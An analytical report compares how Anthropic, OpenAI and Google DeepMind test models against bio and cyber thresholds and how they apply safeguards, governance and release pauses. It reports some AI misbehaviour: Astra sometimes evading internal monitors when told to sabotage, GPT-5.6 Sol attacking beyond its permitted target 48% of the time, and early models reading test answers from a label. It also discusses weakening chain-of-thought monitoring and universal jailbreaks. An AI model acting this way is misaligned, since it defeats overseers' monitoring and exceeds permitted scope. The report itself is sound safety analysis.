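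For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra stayed below the warning level on all four. OpenAI says that setting levels for the new tests was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the older test, Astra predicted how well altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble. It scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's warning level of 0.600 but above the 0.288 scored by a simple method using a public protein model. Anthropic has a similar test from the same supplier, Dyno Therapeutics, but considers a result notable once a model beats that public protein model. The two tests use different data and scoring, so their scores are not comparable, but Astra's result would have been notable under Anthropic's rule even though it is reassuring under OpenAI's.

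Mythos 5.1 did well on most of Anthropic's automated tests. It scored 81% and 87% on the two long virology tasks, both above the 80% level. In a test of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons, mainly because experts found that it had few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

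The strongest evidence in the other direction came from an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease. It is relevant to the threshold for new weapons because that threshold is about replacing rare specialists. In June, each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI and had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans, which the teams finished in 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

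Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It is also somewhat less confident in its Mythos 5.1 decision because experts mostly used an early helpful-only version, which may have been worse at planning than the released model. If so, the test understated the model's abilities, although it was designed to show the model at its most dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor, which the company offers only to vetted organisations because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

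### Cyber results in late 2026

OpenAI initially could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It reached a firm finding less than a month later and released the model with stronger safeguards two days after that.

Astra scored much higher than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. In an OpenAI test based on the kinds of software that contain its own models, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke through one.

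Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, which also helps to show how close the judgement was. OpenAI's finding depends largely on a few long attacks that its own experts supervised. Outsiders cannot repeat them because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products until their makers have fixed the flaws. Still, a working attack on a hardened browser is direct evidence of a dangerous capability. No biology test provides similar evidence, so Astra's biology rating remains a precaution.

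### Why the results can mislead

Many tests are now too easy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored experts by early 2025 on a set of virology questions where the experts averaged 22%. A test that every new model passes can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, argues that Anthropic's assessments for its higher thresholds have drifted as a result from formal tests to "what are largely vibe checks". The phrase fairly describes how much now depends on opinion, though experts who spend hours with a model can find weaknesses that a quiz would not reveal.

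High scores may also come from memory or from flaws in a test. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known browser vulnerabilities, but in one task it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and used another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It retired a protein test partly because some early versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the software. Small technical changes to a test can also affect scores. When Anthropic updated the virology questions to suit newer models, Mythos 5 went from slightly behind Claude Opus 5 to slightly ahead of it.

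Opinions from a small panel can be just as unstable. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. A larger panel would help, but few people have the right knowledge, and a developer has only a short time to consult them before a release.

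Written tests can overstate or understate how much a model helps with laboratory work. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Opus 4. The Active Site trial then showed how large the gap between test scores and practical help could be. The models did very well on biology tests, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Video may be a better way to learn how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Models could close the gap by getting better at guiding people through practical work, and written test scores might not reveal the change.

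Trial participants also differ from real attackers. Active Site's participants had an easier task in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything suspicious. But they could work only during the sessions, had only four hours of training in using AI, and lacked an attacker's motivation. Four in ten of those with AI never gave a model an image of their work. A determined group could spend a year on the same tasks and would probably learn to use the model better.

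Developers can check some of their predictions against real misuse. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attacks by people who abused its models. This evidence involves real attackers, but it arrives after release and covers only the misuse Anthropic detects. It is more useful for cyberattacks, which are common, than for biological attacks, where one missed case could be a catastrophe.

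### False alarms and missed crossings

A developer that wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous spends money on safeguards and may lose sales, and a vaccine researcher may be unable to use the best model for legitimate work. With Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, requests about advanced biology go to a weaker model. If a developer fails to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, most of the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers.

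An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million, and that without them there is some probability, p, of a $10 billion disaster that they would have prevented. They are worth the cost if:

p × $10 billion > $50 million

This is true whenever p is above 0.5%. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage, the safeguards save it money only when p is above 5%. If p is 2%, the company would save money by releasing the model without safeguards, and everyone else would be worse off.

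No current test can distinguish a 2% chance of disaster from a 0.2% chance. When the potential harm is this large, it makes sense to require evidence that a model is safe, and to act if developers cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic explained its decision on Opus 4 this way, and said it concentrated on biological weapons partly because of the potential consequences.

However, once a developer has added safeguards as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models had crossed the threshold for existing weapons, and it continued to treat them as if they had. If they have not, biologists have faced unnecessary restrictions all that time. Larger laboratory trials could settle the question, but they take months, and by the time they finish there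 is usually a newer model.

Anthropic applied a different standard to new weapons. It said Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but added some extra safeguards. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, a model counts as over the threshold until the company can confidently rule that out. By that rule, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as over this threshold too.

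## Deciding what to do when a threshold is reached

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges that its safeguards are good enough. That judgment depends on the kind of release as well as the model, because safeguards that suit a few vetted laboratories may be too weak for the general public. The main frameworks differ on which protections a developer needs and whether it needs them during development or only before release.

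### What each threshold requires

At its critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Level reached | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Security against theft. For cyber, also safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use |
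| OpenAI, Critical | The same test, with stronger safeguards | Safeguards even if OpenAI plans no release, and a halt until it has specified what would be enough |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | A finding that the residual risk is acceptable, with a safety case | Adequate security for the weights |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | A finding that the residual risk is acceptable | Adequate security for the weights |
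| Anthropic, existing weapons | Filters, monitoring and access controls at least as strong as its 2025 protections | Security against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | The same protections, covering more kinds of request | Security against theft |

OpenAI can keep training a model that reaches the High threshold while still developing safeguards against misuse, as long as it protects the model from theft. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, because a thief, an employee or the model itself could cause a disaster before any customer had access. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

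Google DeepMind requires misuse safeguards only for external releases. It thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its own staff from misusing a model, and it has a separate set of levels for models that might act against their developers. For internal use of a model that could break into well-protected systems, OpenAI would therefore require misuse safeguards, while Google DeepMind's misuse rules would require only security for the model's weights.

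Anthropic's policy does not require a model that crosses a misuse threshold to stay unreleased until its safeguards pass a test. The company promises to maintain certain protections and separately recommends a standard for all developers. For existing weapons, it expects to meet that standard. For new weapons, it recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. But it promises only to extend its current protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the threat. This lowers the stakes of the close decision on whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for new weapons. If Anthropic had found that it had, the company would have needed broader filters but could still have released the model.

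The companies also aim for different levels of security. For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind recommends "2+" on the same scale for its critical levels in both weapons and cyber. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For cyber, it accepts that states might want to steal the model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

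### The safeguards for a Critical model

OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards for models at the High level but none for the Critical level, so the company had to decide on safeguards when Astra approached Critical. OpenAI began with isolated testing environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

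OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring by detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If a likely violation is serious and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the model.

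Before release, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to apply stricter limits to accounts that seemed risky. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have access.

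OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor when nobody was pushing it to misbehave. The monitors are therefore a second line of defence, and they would matter most if Astra were less likely to respect those restrictions than OpenAI found.

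### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protections against each, gives evidence that the protections work, and assesses the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.

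| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What the board can do | Must approve the risk report if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing | Can reverse a decision | Not specified |
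| How staff can object | Reports of violations, anonymous if they wish | Reports of violations, and requests for a summary of the group's advice | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independent power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Only the board can overrule the CEO. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

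At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of it afterward. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary, says the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and recommends that it do so next time. At least 200 employees can read each report without redactions, so many people could notice a weak argument, but none of them can block a release.

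Google DeepMind describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the person or committee that accepts the risk. If a release went badly, outsiders would not know whose judgement to question. None of the three companies' frameworks requires approval from an outsider.

### From extra safeguards to stopping development

A developer that is not satisfied with the planned release has several options. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

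| Option | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More safeguards | Strengthens refusals, filters or monitoring | More legitimate requests fail |
| More testing time | Delays release while experts study the model or its safeguards | Lost sales and a later start for useful work |
| Vetted users only | Checks who people are before giving them the dangerous abilities | Many legitimate users have to wait or go without |
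| Online access before weights | Runs the model on its own computers and keeps the weights private | Outside researchers cannot freely study or adapt it |
| Withdrawal | Removes a released model or one of its features | Customers lose a product they rely on |
| Stopping development | Stops training until it can proceed safely | Later models arrive late too |

OpenAI's advisory group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it would normally start near the top of this list. A company can also combine options. For example, it could release a model to everyone with strict filters and remove some of them for approved biologists. It would then rely more on vetting to prevent misuse by those biologists. OpenAI suggests testing such a system by having a red team try to create accounts without detection, since a ban achieves little if the banned person can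 open another account.

The frameworks describe withdrawal in less detail than the other options. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but it does not specify a result that would make it take the model down. Its Frontier Governance Framework comes closer, because it requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. OpenAI could use those conditions to decide in advance when to withdraw a model.

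#### Why releasing the weights is different

A developer can reverse most of these decisions, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a way round the safeguards of an online model, attackers can use it until the developer fixes it, which might take three days. Attackers who have their own copies of the model can keep using the old version indefinitely. The developer cannot monitor those copies, ban their users or restrict them to vetted laboratories. Stopping development would prevent a more dangerous successor but would not affect the model that is already public.

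OpenAI's framework lists three ways malicious users might be stopped from causing severe harm with a dangerous model: the model resists their attempts to get help, monitors catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or vet users, and users can train the model to stop refusing. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that attackers could not easily train it back in. OpenAI therefore treats releasing weights as a new deployment that may need fresh reports, and says tests for such a release should include retraining the model as an attacker might.

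Google DeepMind leaves more room for such a release. It can accept security below its recommended level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. One benefit is that researchers can examine an open model in ways that an online service does not allow. But the company has to decide based on what it knows at the time, and it cannot undo the release if attackers later find a better way to use the model.

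### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the total risk. It has not set a fixed level of acceptable risk, so larger expected benefits could justify more risk.

For existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the argument depends on several layers of protection. Anthropic lists seven in one risk report: filters that block answers as the model writes them, checks of past conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence on attackers, rapid response, and security for the model weights. It assesses its weaker models separately from the stronger ones that have these protections. For the stronger models, it prioritizes "universal jailbreaks" that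 are highly effective and publicly known, and considers how available they are and how it fixes them.

In an earlier plan, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. This is a greater concern than a trick that works once, because making a weapon involves many separate problems, and an attacker who needed a new trick for each would probably give up or attract attention. The argument is therefore that dangerous help is hard to get repeatedly, which is easier to defend than claiming that nobody will ever get any.

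The August 2026 report exposed a gap in these protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A filter's test results say nothing about conversations that bypass it. Suppose that a filter stops 97% of dangerous requests, but 5% of those requests come through a channel that it does not cover (the figures are invented). The share that gets through is:

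0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.9%

That is more than twice the 3% implied by a test of the filter. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to be seeking a weapon, and the company can identify them more easily. But any argument about residual risk during those eleven months was wrong if it assumed the filters covered everyone, however well they performed in tests.

The disclosure also shows the value of writing the argument down. Anthropic has promised to keep its safeguards consistent with its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports but now welcomes them, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering that the filters were off if Anthropic had not reported it.

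### What a clean red-team record can show

Developers rely on red teams for much of their evidence that safeguards work. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance, p, of getting past the safeguards, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no breach in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

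(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Attempts without a breach | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the safeguards stopped all of 90 test attempts, that would be just enough to support the 96.7% block rate required in the earlier invented example. Supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300 attempts, all of them stopped.

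Red-team attempts are seldom independent, however. Suppose nine testers each have one idea and try ten variations of it. If all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the 90 attempts provide only as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the highest failure rate consistent with the results rises from 3.3% to 28%. A developer that reports only the number of attempts leaves out how many different approaches the testers tried, which is what readers most need to know.

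Attackers can also share what they find. If a model's safeguards withstand 3,000 independent attempts to break them, their failure rate could still be 0.1%. If 1,000 people then made one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeded could be as high as 63%. That person could publish the method, and the failure rate for everyone who copied it might be close to 100% until the developer fixed it. The average failure rate before release is therefore a poor measure of this danger. It is more useful to measure how long someone takes to find a reusable method and how quickly the developer then responds.

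OpenAI reports that Astra refused an average of 91.5% of requests across many prompts in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra system card also describes a separate test that accounts for persistent attackers. In it, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes for a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them. This standard is harder and more realistic, but the test covers only the model, without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI uses in its products, so it does not measure how often attackers would get past the whole system.

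The frameworks do not require any particular failure rate or number of attempts. OpenAI's staff set a target for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong, since a company could call a risk "sufficiently minimized" after 30 clean attempts or after 3,000.

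### Written conditions for halting

Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine stated conditions for halting a release and eight stated conditions for halting development. These counts do not measure how easily a company could satisfy or avoid the conditions.

OpenAI has the plainest rule, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it can also end the halt. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model. Instead, it described its safeguards for Astra in a series of posts, which began eleven days before it announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI did pause some training, but the framework did not state what the company would have to do before resuming.

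OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. Google DeepMind has a similar rule for releases. It continues development only if the model's weights are adequately secured, but does not say what happens if they are not. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model over a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

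METR's count included Anthropic's old policy, under which the company would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development or release only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, and would "strongly consider" a pause in all other cases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra.

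A more useful condition would specify an event that others could recognise, the action that follows and the evidence needed to resume. For example, a company could promise to suspend access to a model's biology features if anyone found a universal jailbreak, and to restore access only after a new group of testers had tried a stated number of different approaches without success. Companies have an understandable reason to avoid such a rule, since it would sometimes stop a safe release, but a company that can decide afterwards how much evidence is enough has not committed itself to much.

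### If a competitor goes ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic both consider that a competitor may be less careful. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

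Anthropic approaches the problem from the other side, by listing the situations in which it would be stricter.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
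| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, in which a company would feel most pressure to continue, but it follows from the others. The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic uses only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a team design a pandemic pathogen but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would cross a misuse threshold without triggering either promise to delay.

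#### The argument for these clauses

Holding back a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If two models are equally good at a dangerous task and only one has safeguards, attackers will use the other, and the safeguards will mainly affect legitimate users. Anthropic adds that a company that stopped while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says it had hoped that by the time models became this capable, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate safeguards. A promise to act alone seemed to have fewer drawbacks when the company expected that help.

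There is also a case for stating the exception in advance, since a company under severe competitive pressure might abandon an unconditional promise anyway. Publishing the exception at least lets readers see what OpenAI would have to show before it lowered its safeguards.

#### The objection

The clauses weaken a threshold when it is most likely to matter. Both companies promised in Seoul not to release a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. A competitor's release does not make a dangerous model safer, and the total risk may still be far above what either company once called acceptable. A company that invokes its clause also judges its competitor's safeguards while losing customers to that competitor, and may know little about how those safeguards work. thezvi argues more broadly that companies should honour thresholds even when a particular crossing seems harmless,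 because "that is what commitments are for".

The comparison also works only if the two models are substitutes. If the careful company's model is better at the dangerous task, easier to use or available in more countries, releasing it with weaker safeguards gives attackers something new. OpenAI's condition about overall risk covers this in principle, but its staff would need good estimates of how much risk each model adds, and those estimates are the weakest part of the process.

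OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would keep two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each could lower its safeguards only if they stayed stricter than the other's. The least careful developer could still lead everyone else to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Google DeepMind also takes rivals' models into account but has no equivalent requirement.

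The procedures for such a decision provide some protection. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. If the company also judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, but its framework requires no special approval from the board. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no exception based on what competitors do, so the company would still have to justify the remaining risk as acceptable for models covered by Californian or European rules.

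## Releases that were halted, delayed or restricted

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models with extra restrictions, offered others only to selected users, and twice delayed work on an unreleased model. A written threshold required only some of these steps. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei in mid-February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released the model later that month with its standard protections.

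Three months later, after its trial of written attack plans, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for existing weapons. The company's rule required stronger protections in that case.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, blocked help with the long series of steps involved in making a weapon. The company also made the model's weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

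Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but with its standard protections, because the tests had ruled out the danger for that model. Both models came from the same company and faced the same competitors, so the test results must explain most of the difference in protections. Opus 4 is therefore one of the clearest examples of a threshold changing what a company did.

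Anthropic announced no delay to Opus 4, and the public could immediately use it for everything except a narrow group of requests. That restriction remains in place because the company still treats its stronger models as if they had crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's first High models

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI published its plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security. A month later came the first model it treated as High, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice create a biological threat, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and used automated monitors to check conversations about biology.

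OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability for cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, without having shown that the model could automate a whole attack. OpenAI offered the model to paying ChatGPT users but initially held back access through its API, the service that lets developers build a model into their own software. It also redirected some suspicious requests to a weaker model and let security professionals apply for fuller access.

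The Preparedness Framework required these safeguards before release, and OpenAI released each model once it judged them sufficient. Any delay this caused is hard to estimate because OpenAI can develop safeguards while it trains a High model and has not published the release dates it would have chosen without them.

The High safeguards have remained in place for later models. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, as High for cyberattacks. Most users can now still use a model rated High, but with more refusals and identity checks.

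### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. In April 2026, it announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to organisations that build or defend important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Mythos Preview had found serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before attackers had a similarly capable tool.

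No written threshold required Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its decision did not stem from the policy. Under the policy, the company could have released the model to everyone with the protections against biological and chemical weapons that it already used for other models.

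Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. Its next Mythos model, which it described in a system card in June, had a public version with more restrictions, called Claude Fable 5. The public therefore waited about two months for a version of Anthropic's best model. The company still limits the full Mythos model to vetted organisations.

The evidence on whether defenders used their head start well is mixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the firm counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some fixes may be missing from the list, but holding back a model gives little protection if maintainers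 can't keep up with the flaws it finds.

### OpenAI's Astra

#### The pause in August

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra. It announced this conclusion the next day and named the threshold. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

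OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical when it began this pause, so the Preparedness Framework did not yet require one. The pause was narrower than the framework's halt on all further development, since work on Astra that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI did not publish how much work it had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause affected most of the project or only a few experiments.

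#### The final classification and the release

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. It was the first model to receive that rating from the company, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI published Astra's system card and began the release on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause.

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and said it would become available over the following days to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, through OpenAI's API and through Amazon's cloud service. The released version supports only defensive cyber work, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI makes the more advanced functions available in stages through Daybreak,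 its programme for defenders.

Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI "releases it anyway". The framework allows this, and OpenAI ended the pause when it judged that its safeguards were strong enough. The company had not announced a release date before August, so the 27 days are the time between two announcements, and the delay to customers may have been shorter.

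#### Evidence for and against the release

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra would be less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack systems on its own initiative. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result is less relevant to misuse, because a criminal who asks Astra to attack a hospital has already chosen the target. The important safeguards against misuse are refusals, monitoring and limits on access.

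One of OpenAI's controls also looked weaker by the time of release. In August, the company introduced monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. As InfoQ notes, OpenAI reported in the system card a substantial decline in how well monitors can use that reasoning to detect what the model is doing. OpenAI also used detectors that inspect the model's internal activity.

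OpenAI made Astra available to the paying public within days of its first release, while Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for about two months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because by September defenders had been using a powerful model for five months and the public already had access to stronger models than in April. Still, it shows that a company with a stricter written rule does not always restrict a release more.

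### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026) had announced this in an essay published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down. He also announced several restrictions on Anthropic's own work, with different reasons and end points.

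| Restriction | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |
| Limit on internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | January at the earliest, after at least six weeks |
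| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves AI | An experiment with no end date |

Some reports combined the pause in pretraining, the initial stage of training a new model, with the pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as extra time to strengthen safeguards before a model's release. But in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei applies the six weeks only to pretraining. The release pause has no fixed length.

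Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January, but its existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had released the two newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

#### Whether a misuse threshold caused the release pause

Misuse was the reason for the release pause. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei does not name a threshold there or specify whether the problem concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks or both.

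The "standard" also seems stricter than the written policy. Amodei describes a standard that rises as models become more capable, while the policy requires Anthropic only to maintain its 2025 protections and, for new weapons, to extend them to more kinds of request. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, the July version was still in force, so the company had not added the new standard to the policy.

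Anthropic may have discovered the weakness through better testing. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that on 6 October it met its February goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find weaknesses). It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bug bounties that ran from April to September. A system that good at finding jailbreaks could well reveal that the classifiers were not ready for a stronger model, though Anthropic has not said that this happened.

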